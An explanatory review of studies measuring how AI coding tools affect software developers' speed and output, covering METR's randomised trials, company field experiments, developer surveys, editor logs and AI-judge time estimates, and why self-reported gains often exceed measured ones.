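Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and decided that the studies were too different to average into one number. They counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, while a typical study used about five. They found that objective and statistically tested results were less often positive than developers' opinions.

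### Few trials of agents

Randomised trials of interactive or autonomous agents are hard to find. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that every productivity study it reviews examined code completion or chat. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes studies of people working with agents as "emerging but sparse". In the best-known trial with more recent tools, by Becker and colleagues, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI in early 2025.

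In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They recruited regular users of a copilot, which offers completions or chat, and compared it with an agent. The agent reduced the effort tasks required and helped users complete some they might not have managed otherwise, but they did not always understand what it was doing. Because the study compared two AI tools, it provides little evidence of how much faster either is than working without AI.

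Some larger studies of agents did not use random assignment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who chose to adopt command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, including an agent mode, so the 24% is a gain on top of whatever those tools provided, even though it is almost identical to the autocomplete result from three years earlier.

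A control group without AI is now difficult to recruit. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join its newer trial because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably lowers its estimate of the speedup. An employer can avoid this problem by withdrawing the tools itself. A large Indian IT services firm did this in August 2026 for a one-day experiment, which Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*.

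The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 of the firm's employees to three groups, expecting about 5,000 to turn up. They assigned 849 to work without AI, 2,977 to use GitHub Copilot with a weaker model, Claude Haiku, and 2,980 to use Copilot with a choice of Haiku and two stronger Claude models. Each person had two sessions of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The tasks involved adding features to an internal application whose code had never been online, so it could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers marked the work with hidden tests and told participants only how many they had passed.

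In one session participants received the requirements as a formal specification, and in the other they had to extract them from an interview with someone who had no technical background. The interview session includes requirements gathering, which the web server experiment left out, but neither experiment includes review or maintenance. The registration, dated 10 August, contains no results and does not specify whether participants could use Copilot's agent mode.

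The researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt when given the pasted specification. Developers meet plenty of such tasks in ordinary work, so the trial may understate the time AI saves over a normal week. The developers in the group without AI also lost their usual AI tools without warning, so they may perform worse than developers who are used to working unaided.

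## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

The early timed trials used invented tasks, and the company experiments counted pull requests, which can change in size when developers start using a new tool. In 2025 Becker and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by timing experienced developers on real tasks defined in advance. The developers took 19% longer with AI. In METR's follow-up, which began that August, tasks took less time with AI, but by then so many developers disliked working without it that METR doubted its estimate.

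### How the 2025 trial worked

Becker and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. Of the 51 people who filled in an interest form, about 20 qualified, and 16 supplied the final data. Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years and made 1,500 commits. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

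The developers first listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway. They split up large jobs where they could, so that most tasks would take no more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. When it was forbidden, they also had to switch off AI autocomplete, but could still use a search engine.

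METR gave most of the developers a Cursor subscription, and all of them had a short training call. When AI was allowed, they used Cursor's agent on 55% of tasks and its chat window on 48%, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, when interactive agents were only a few months old.

After finishing a task, the developer opened a pull request as usual and recorded her working time before and after review. Only her active work counted, so if the reviewer took three days to reply and she then spent 20 minutes on corrections, she added 20 minutes. The trial therefore left out the reviewer's labour and any time the change spent waiting.

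By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if she couldn't, and F is her forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is then e^β − 1, and a β of about 0.17 gives the 19%. Without the correction, the average time was 34% longer with AI.

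### A slowdown the developers did not notice

The 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

Nobody had expected this result. Becker and colleagues had also asked outside experts to predict it from a detailed description of the trial, and offered them more money for more accurate predictions.

| Who estimated the effect | When | Change in time with AI |
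|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Without seeing the results | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | Without seeing the results | −38% |
| The developers | Before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers | After the study | −20% |
| Becker and colleagues, from recorded times | After the study | +19% |

The fourth row is the most surprising, because by then the developers had spent weeks working both with and without AI. Work that would have taken them 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken 80.

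A developer could easily have missed the 19% slowdown. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours, and never did the same task twice. To notice the slowdown, they would have had to know how long each task done with AI would have taken without it. Becker and colleagues could detect it only by comparing 246 tasks.

Although the developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They also had some idea of where AI would help most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third. On other tasks, the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank.

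The developers reported the measured times themselves, but these times deserve more trust than their impressions because writing down how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. The researchers also checked the times against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own figures.

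### What might explain the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other ten.

One of the five is the developers' overoptimism, which may help explain how an optional tool could slow them down. A developer who believed AI was saving her 20% of her time had no reason to stop using it.

Some evidence also suggested that familiarity with the code contributed to the slowdown. For the second half of the tasks, the developers rated in advance how well they knew that kind of work and how much documentation they would need. They slowed down more with AI on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. AI seemed more useful for unfamiliar work. One developer was working for the first time with Git hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points such as when someone makes a commit, and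 thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

The evidence on project size is weaker. Developers described an agent that started editing unrelated parts of a long file, and a large restructuring in which AI introduced as many errors as it fixed. Becker and colleagues also contrast their old, million-line projects with the newer, simpler ones in earlier trials. That contrast fits Peng and colleagues' toy web server well, but fits the Google trial less well, because engineers there had to navigate the company's own codebase.

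The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but about 9% reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

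The fifth explanation is that mature projects have unwritten requirements. One developer described a line of code that the team knew had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility (keeping software working for people who depend on an older version). The model lacked this information. METR saw something similar when it let Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on issues from several of the same projects. The model often got the core of the change right but left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

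The six explanations that Becker and colleagues considered unlikely mostly concern the way they ran the trial:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Developers were not used to Cursor's editor | Those who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | In recordings, they used AI on 3 of 54 tasks that ruled it out, and used it on about five in six tasks that allowed it |
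| Developers left certain tasks unfinished | Those who finished all their assigned tasks took 21% longer with AI |
| The time measure was faulty | Screen recordings gave nearly the same result |
| The result depended on the statistical method | Four other calculations gave similar results |
| The models were out of date | Developers mostly used the leading models of the time |

Some of the unresolved explanations would change what the slowdown means. For example, AI may have led developers to do more within each task, so that they took longer but also produced more. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but the difference could be due to chance, and the slowdown was smaller among developers who noticed their tasks growing. AI may also have made the work easier without making it faster, a trade that developers might accept more readily than their employers.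 Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

Becker and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one of these findings. A comparison between two groups of tasks within a sample of 246 is very noisy, and with 21 explanations to check, a few patterns will probably appear by chance.

### Sample size, experience with the tools and other settings

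The trial randomised each task separately, so the precision of its estimate depends largely on the number of tasks (246) rather than the number of developers (16). Becker and colleagues calculated their main confidence interval on this basis. Allowing for similarities between tasks by the same developer gave similar intervals, and also treating the 16 developers as a random sample from a larger group gave a somewhat wider one. Because the main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, even a slightly wider one might include no effect. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, and much stronger evidence that it did not save them the 24% of their time they had forecast, since that figure is far outside the interval.

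Another objection is that the developers were new to the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, many for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without it, and that the result barely changed when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did.

The effect of more than 50 hours of Cursor experience is harder to assess. At first, only one developer in the data had that much experience, and he appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. This encouraged the view that developers need long practice with the tool to benefit from it. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the estimated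 speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may lose some of their skill at working without AI, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

The result may also not apply to other developers, and METR largely agrees with its critics about this. Becker and colleagues say that they have no evidence against a speedup for most software developers, or for small new projects and unfamiliar code, and they make no claim about future models. METR (2025) wrote a month after the paper came out that it had thought hard about how to present a surprising result that people seemed likely to misinterpret. The tasks were also not fully typical of work on these projects. Developers said the tasks were shorter than usual, and none involved reviewing other people's code or discussing designs.

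### The follow-up and its missing tasks

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025. It was much larger than the first, with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. The basic procedure was the same, but agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become much more common.

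| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no effect. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole change among the original developers, because the intervals before and after overlap only between +2% and +9%. Better tools may well explain much of it, but the ten who returned were not a random selection from the 16, and they worked on different tasks for lower pay.

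The result for the new recruits is somewhat at odds with METR's explanation of the first trial. If large, mature projects made AI less useful, the new recruits, who worked on smaller and younger projects, should have gained more, but their estimated time saving was smaller. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this could be due to chance. The two groups may also have differed in which tasks they submitted, a problem that affected the whole trial.

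Developers still supplied their own tasks, knowing they would probably have to do half of them without AI. This had seemed a small sacrifice in early 2025. By late 2025, according to METR, more developers were refusing to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

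This can distort the result even though the coin flip works perfectly. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. On eight of them AI saves very little, and she would finish each in 3.8 hours. The other two are tedious conversions of old code, which she could finish with AI in one hour each. If she submits all ten, the expected result is

average time with AI = (8 × 3.8 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 3.24 hours

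S = (3.24 ÷ 4) − 1 = −19%

If she keeps the two conversions out of the trial, the average with AI becomes 3.8 hours and the result is −5%. This estimate is accurate for the eight tasks she submitted, but it misses most of what she gains from AI. Doubling the number of tasks or repeating the coin flip wouldn't help, because the tasks she withholds are never included in the coin flip.

Refusals to take part have a similar effect. If three developers each save 5% and a fourth, who saves 50%, declines, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, while the average for all four is about 16%.

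The bias runs in this direction only if developers can tell which tasks AI would help with. The first trial suggests that they can, at least roughly, since tasks with a larger forecast saving showed less of a slowdown. It also suggests that the savings they miss out on may be smaller than they imagine, because even the tasks with the highest forecasts showed no dramatic gain in 2025, though they showed no slowdown either.

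### Pay, unfinished tasks and parallel agents

METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. Someone who finds it painful to work without AI might do so for $150 but not for $50. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing tasks, but accepts that the lower rate probably contributed.

Some developers failed to finish tasks they had submitted that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up mainly on the hard ones, the remaining work without AI looks quicker than it should. Suppose a developer has four such tasks, three that take two hours and one that takes ten. If she never finishes the long one, her average without AI falls from four hours to two, and AI looks less useful by comparison. Adjusting for forecasts, as METR did in 2025, would correct for a task that looked long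 from the start, but not for one that turned out unexpectedly hard. This hardly mattered in the first trial, because developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it.

Agents also made time harder to measure. In early 2025 developers usually waited for the AI or watched it work. By the end of the year, many started an agent on one task and turned to another while it ran. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes briefing an agent, does something else for an hour and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. She could report either 30 minutes or 90. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, reporting 30 minutes would suggest that AI cut the time by 50%, while reporting 90 would suggest that it added 50%. Active time is the better measure of her labour, but it is hard to record when she is switching between several agents and answering their questions.

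The finished work was not always equivalent either. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they used AI. Others had started choosing different work that suited the agents. In May 2026, METR distinguished three ways to measure the benefit in such cases: the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks, and the gain in value. A developer might finish her old tasks 5% faster and also build a small testing tool in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. That is a tenfold speedup on the tool, but if the tool is worth only two hours of her time, she has gained much less than nine hours of value. A trial that times a fixed list of old tasks would not count the tool.

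### A larger speedup of unknown size

METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before, and that its new estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. It bases this on the developers and tasks missing from its data and on interviews with participants. METR calls the data only very weak evidence about how large the improvement is.

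The size of the gap depends on how much work developers held back and how much AI would have helped with it. The figure of 30% to 50% refers to developers who withheld at least one task, so the share of missing tasks could be much lower. If all tasks would take equally long without AI, then

overall saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

where w is the share of tasks withheld. Take the new recruits' estimated saving of 4%. If they withheld a tenth of their tasks and AI would have halved the time on those, the overall saving would be about 9%. If they withheld three-tenths and AI would have saved 80%, it would be about 27%. Both cases are consistent with the results. METR adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing people may include the heaviest users of AI, whose gains are of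 most interest.

METR's view also calls for some caution because it rests partly on conversations with developers, and the first trial showed that developers could believe in a speedup that had not happened. METR acknowledges that this problem applies to the very large gains some participants reported. What developers did, such as refusing tasks, is stronger evidence for a larger effect than how much faster they said they had become.

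### New designs and a trial without a no-AI group

METR set out several ways to continue the research, but most would fix one weakness and introduce another. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a few hours, but would provide less evidence about long projects. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those facing weeks without AI would be even more likely to refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise because nobody would work under both conditions.

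METR also planned to make more use of records of ordinary work, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone, none of which require anyone to give up AI. According to *研究笔记*, the Chinese version of METR's list of research notes, it had published one study of such records a week earlier, an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions. In May 2026 METR followed with a survey of 349 technical workers.

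METR also considered returning to fixed tasks, which it sets itself so that participants can't withhold the ones where AI helps most. It tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5.

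METR then compared how quickly the two groups made progress. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so

speedup = 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This is a large gain from a change of model alone, and much larger than either estimate in the follow-up trial. But the pilot compares two AI models on one research task, while the earlier trials compare AI with no AI on hundreds of ordinary software tasks. Because everyone in the pilot had AI, METR did not have to persuade anyone to work without it, but it could not measure how much faster either group was than people working unaided. The pilot task also had an unusually clear goal, since participants could run the program and see whether it had become faster. Developers in the 2025 trial worked on mature projects, where they also had to satisfy a reviewer and unwritten requirements.

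## How self-reports compare with measurements

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the problem that weakened METR's follow-up trial. They are also cheap and can cover many kinds of work. But the answers may be unreliable. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Answers in recent surveys range from less than an hour saved a week to work done three times as fast, partly because the surveys ask about different quantities.

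### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of the work, and the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

Both answers can be true. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. By hand it would have taken ten hours and with AI it takes one, but without AI nobody would have built it. In a 40-hour week she builds four such dashboards and spends the other 36 hours on analysis, where AI doesn't help her. Then

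speed = hours the same work would have taken without AI ÷ hours it took = (36 + 40) ÷ 40 = 1.9

She can truthfully report that AI nearly doubled her speed. Without AI, though, she would have spent those four hours on more analysis. If each dashboard is worth as much to the project as an hour and a half of analysis, then

value = value of the week with AI ÷ value of the week without AI = (36 + 6) ÷ 40 = 1.05

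which is a gain of 5%. If each dashboard is worth only half an hour of analysis, the ratio is 0.95 and she would have done better not to build them. Value can also rise faster than speed, for instance if a dashboard exposes an error that would have ruined the project.

In METR's terms, the 1.9 is her speedup on new tasks. Her speed on the analysis, which makes up her old tasks, hasn't changed. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's internal surveys count everything they now do with AI, which would inflate estimates like the fourfold gain Anthropic reported.

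Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to estimate. METR asked respondents how long they would have needed without AI to produce the same value as they did last month, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in that month without AI. The two answers should roughly agree, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced about half as much in one. They differed noticeably, which surprised METR.

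The sample doesn't represent developers in general. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Those who did may have thought more about AI than most people or have unusual views on it. A quarter were software engineers and 37% were academics or PhD students. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and so gave lower, more accurate estimates. They may instead have lowered their estimates too far, or their work may benefit less from AI. If knowing about one experiment can change people's answers, some of the differences between respondents probably reflect what they have read about AI.

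METR also checked the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts did not fit its sense of what agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity, not value. It had too little information about the last two. METR still considers the survey's averages plausible, but accepts that people might have given lower figures if they had thought for longer.

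### Hours saved per week

Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, asks developers how many hours they save. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share who say they save at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. A Swiss news report, Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), gives the 2026 figure as 25%. The share fell even though the tools improved a lot that year.

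Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) found that 1% of developers said they saved less than 4 hours a week with AI, 31% said 4 to 10, 46% said 11 to 20, 19% said 21 to 30 and 3% said more than 30. Even if everyone saved only the minimum in the range they chose, the average would be about 11 hours, more than a quarter of a 40-hour week. Atlassian ran the survey in March 2025, while many of METR's developers were working more slowly with AI.

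Atlassian asked about the whole working week, including searching for information and writing documentation, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But its report cites an estimate that developers spend only 16% of their time writing code, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week, so most of the saving would have had to come from other work.

The fall from 68% to 26% is hard to interpret because the surveys differed. In 2025 Atlassian surveyed 3,500 people in six countries, half of them managers. In 2026 it surveyed over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders. A drop of 42 points is far too large to be random sampling error, but a change in recruitment or in the answer options could produce much of it. Inside IT does not give the wording of the 2026 question.

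Atlassian has compared answers to different questions before. In 2024 it asked how much AI tools improved productivity, with five options from "not at all" to "extremely". In 2025 it asked how many hours they saved, and described the result as a sizeable jump from 2024. Its report also treats the same 70% of managers as saying both that developers save over a quarter of their time and that the team "as a whole" saves at least ten hours a week. These claims are not equivalent, because ten hours a week across a team of eight is only an hour and a quarter each.

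Some of the fall may still be real. Inside IT reports that 87% of the 2026 professionals agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. It also reports that 72% found more friction in the development process than before AI. That 72% may include people who noticed no change, because InfoQ reports that 28% noticed clearly less friction and the two figures add up to 100%.

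METR's respondents reported the opposite trend over almost the same period. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because a developer who fills every hour she saves with more work could report both higher output and no time saved.

A survey at the bank BNY Mellon found much smaller savings than either of Atlassian's. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, analysed 2,989 engineers' responses about GitHub Copilot, and around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Atlassian's figures should be higher because it asked about all generative AI tools, but the answer options also differed. BNY Mellon's ran from no savings to "2+ hours per week", while Atlassian's lowest option was "less than 4 hours". The middle option was 31 to 60 minutes for BNY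 Mellon and 11 to 20 hours for Atlassian. People who have never measured their savings may take the options as a hint about what is normal and choose something near the middle.

Neither set of options let developers report that AI had slowed them down. Those developers would have had to choose "no time savings" at BNY Mellon and "less than 4 hours" in Atlassian's survey.

### Perceptions and logs

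The best check on a self-report is a measurement of the same quantity for the same person. METR knows of only one study that combined a survey with a field experiment in this way, its own 2025 trial. Other research often compares some people's perceptions with other people's behaviour.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers with logs from JetBrains code editors. The logs cover 800 devices from October 2022 to October 2024. Half the devices belonged to people who used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half to people who never used it. The study also surveyed 62 professionals who had used AI for coding, but did not link their answers to the logs.

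| Activity in the logs | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month | Related survey question | Respondents who reported an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | Productivity | 82% |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | Editing one's own code | 44% |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | Use of external code | 37% |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | Switching between tasks | 26% |
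| Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 | Code quality | 48% |

Half of the respondents thought they edited their code about as often as before, but in the logs, AI users' deletions rose steadily. More typing explains only part of this rise, because their deletions grew by about 17 for every 100 extra characters, compared with about 10 for non-users. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI has changed developers' work in ways they don't always notice.

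That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence that anyone was mistaken. The survey respondents mostly used ChatGPT, and the "non-users" in the logs may have used it too, since the researchers only checked for JetBrains' assistant. The survey questions and the logs also measure different things. More typing is a doubtful sign of productivity when the tool is supposed to write the code, and a return to the editor could follow a quick look at the documentation, which the developer wouldn't think of as switching tasks. The changes were also gradual enough to be easy to miss. Monthly returns to the editor rose by 6.4 each month, which adds up to about seven more per working day after two years.

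The review by Wittig and colleagues covers many more studies. Among those that explicitly examined productivity, the researchers separated the effects that developers had perceived from those measured objectively:

| Type of result | Number | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

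The difference is statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because several results often come from the same study. They recorded only the direction of each effect, so a 2% gain counts the same as a 50% gain. The perceived and objective results come largely from different studies, with different tools and tasks, so the table can't show how far any group of developers overestimated the tools' effect.

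Survey wording and the way reviewers classify results may also make perceptions look more positive. Wittig and colleagues cite the survey item "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Disagreeing could mean either that the respondent noticed no change or that they became slower. When a study reported the shares of different answers, the reviewers classified it by the most common one unless the top two were within five percentage points. A survey in which 50% of developers reported a gain and 40% reported no change would therefore count as positive.

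### Estimates by AI judges

METR has also tried replacing the developer's estimate with an AI model's. In its analysis of Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, METR used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise what the agent had done in each session. GPT-5, also from OpenAI, then used the summary and the code changes to judge which requests had succeeded and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful work. METR told it to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

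For the time actually spent, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. Then

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent with AI

If a researcher typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows, her time counts as two hours. If the judge estimates that the work would have taken nine hours without AI, her speedup factor for that day is 4.5.

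The factors for seven METR staff ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR calls them a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower.

The judge seems to overestimate how long work would take without AI. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 made by people, and in most cases the judge's were longer, typically within a factor of two or three. The judge tends to count work as successful when someone closes a session without complaint. It also reads each transcript separately, so it can count work that the person undid in the next session. It estimates the time for a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff are usually specialists in what they do and would have been quicker.

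The human estimates are also uncertain. In 26 of the 34 cases, staff were guessing how long their own work would have taken without AI, so METR had tested the judge mainly against self-reports. The judge is often wrong by a factor of two, so its low-end estimate of a factor of 1.5 may mean no saving at all. A factor of 13 is harder to attribute to judging error.

The calculated time spent with AI can be too low or too high. If the researcher reads the agent's code for 40 minutes without typing, the calculation can miss up to 40 minutes, which raises the factor. If she types one short reply and goes to lunch, a full ten-minute window is counted, which lowers the factor.

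The transcripts also leave out most work done without Claude Code. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and another four hours in meetings. Her factor for the day is

(4 × 4 + 4) ÷ 8 = 2.5

She might gain more from other AI tools outside these sessions, but METR thinks this is unlikely to have raised the overall figure above the factor for its own staff.

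The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Working with several agents may be a real advantage that METR's trials didn't measure, because developers in those trials did one task at a time. But the extra agents may have done less valuable work.

METR asked several of its staff to estimate their own speedup at the end of the day or the next morning. All their estimates were below the automated judge's, most well below. The staff may have been unusually cautious, since METR employees also gave the lowest answers in its survey.

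Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adapted the method to public pull requests. It looked at 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged change without AI, and Epoch took the median estimate. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

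In the second quarter of 2026, contributors did work on 8% of their working days that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. In the second half of 2025, when Epoch had much more data, it was about 1%, so most of the increase came in 2026.

Epoch's figures do not include the time contributors spent, so they can't yield a time savings factor. Epoch also assigned work to days by commit date. If an engineer worked on a change for three days but committed it all on the third, all the estimated time would be assigned to that day. The size of the estimates also depended on the model. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day estimated at 12 hours using one model could easily exceed 24 using another.

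The judges' estimates could have grown as agents wrote more of the repository, even if the features had not. AI tends to write longer code, and the judges estimated how long it would take to reproduce exactly the code that the engineer merged. The increase over time would still be informative if the judges overestimated by the same proportion throughout, but Epoch had no measured times to test this against. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, and Epoch calls its figures an upper bound on time saved.

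### Possible reasons for overestimation

Developers can overstate their productivity gains from AI because they misjudge how long a task would have taken without it. They can also estimate that time correctly but forget that they would never have done the task without AI.

There is direct evidence that AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's transcript study, a staff member looked at eight of the pull requests used to check the judge and said that three and a half of them would not have been done without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Anthropic's staff reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. The difference between speed and value in METR's survey also fits this explanation. But changed tasks can't explain why developers misjudged AI's effect in the 2025 trial, because they chose their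 tasks before learning whether they could use AI.

A more promising explanation for that trial is that developers' estimates left out the time they spent waiting for AI and checking its output. They did spend time on both when they could use AI, but it's only a conjecture that they didn't count it. In Atlassian's survey, 65% of respondents reported extra review work, which suggests that many developers do notice this time. They are less likely to count the time their colleagues lose to AI, because survey questions are usually about the respondent's own savings. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders say they spend more time than developers managing and correcting AI output.

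AI may also make work feel shorter by making it easier. Some participants in METR's trial found working with AI less tiring, but none of these studies tested whether people misjudged time more on tasks that felt easier. The survey at BNY Mellon offers some indirect evidence against a strong version of the idea. Although 86% of the engineers were satisfied with Copilot, most reported small time savings, and the correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite reporting savings of no more than half an hour a week, so they evidently didn't treat liking the tool as proof that it saved time. Chen and colleagues could not get reliable usage data for all the engineers, so nobody knows whether the satisfied ones overestimated more.

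Another conjecture is that developers overestimate their gains because they remember an afternoon when an agent finished a week's work more vividly than twenty small delays. This might explain some of the tenfold answers in METR's survey, but so might carelessness or a different idea of value. Researchers could test it by asking developers for an estimate after every task and another at the end of the month. If memorable successes distort the answers, the monthly estimate should be higher than the combined task estimates.

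Developers may also have a reason to speak well of AI tools. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 60% of developers said their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity. A developer at such a company might hesitate to tell her employer that the tool slows her down, though she has less reason to worry in an anonymous survey.

### What developers can report reliably

Some measurements need information that only self-reports can provide. METR had to ask its staff which pull requests they would have skipped without AI, because the transcripts couldn't show this. Developers also sometimes criticise the tools. Of the eight assessments of the AI itself that Wittig and colleagues classified, five were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented code.

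Developers can also identify effects that nobody is measuring. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people at BNY Mellon, who mentioned their technical expertise and sense of ownership of the code as well as speed. A count of pull requests would not show that a developer no longer understood a system she had to maintain. Eleven interviews at one bank can't show how common such effects are, but researchers can use them to decide what to measure.

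Repeating a survey would make the answers more useful. METR wants to question the same people again, partly to compare their forecast for March 2027, a median gain in value of 2.5 times, with what they report then. If each person overestimates by a similar proportion every time, the surveys could still show the trend accurately even though the reported gains are too high. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the value of other people's work.

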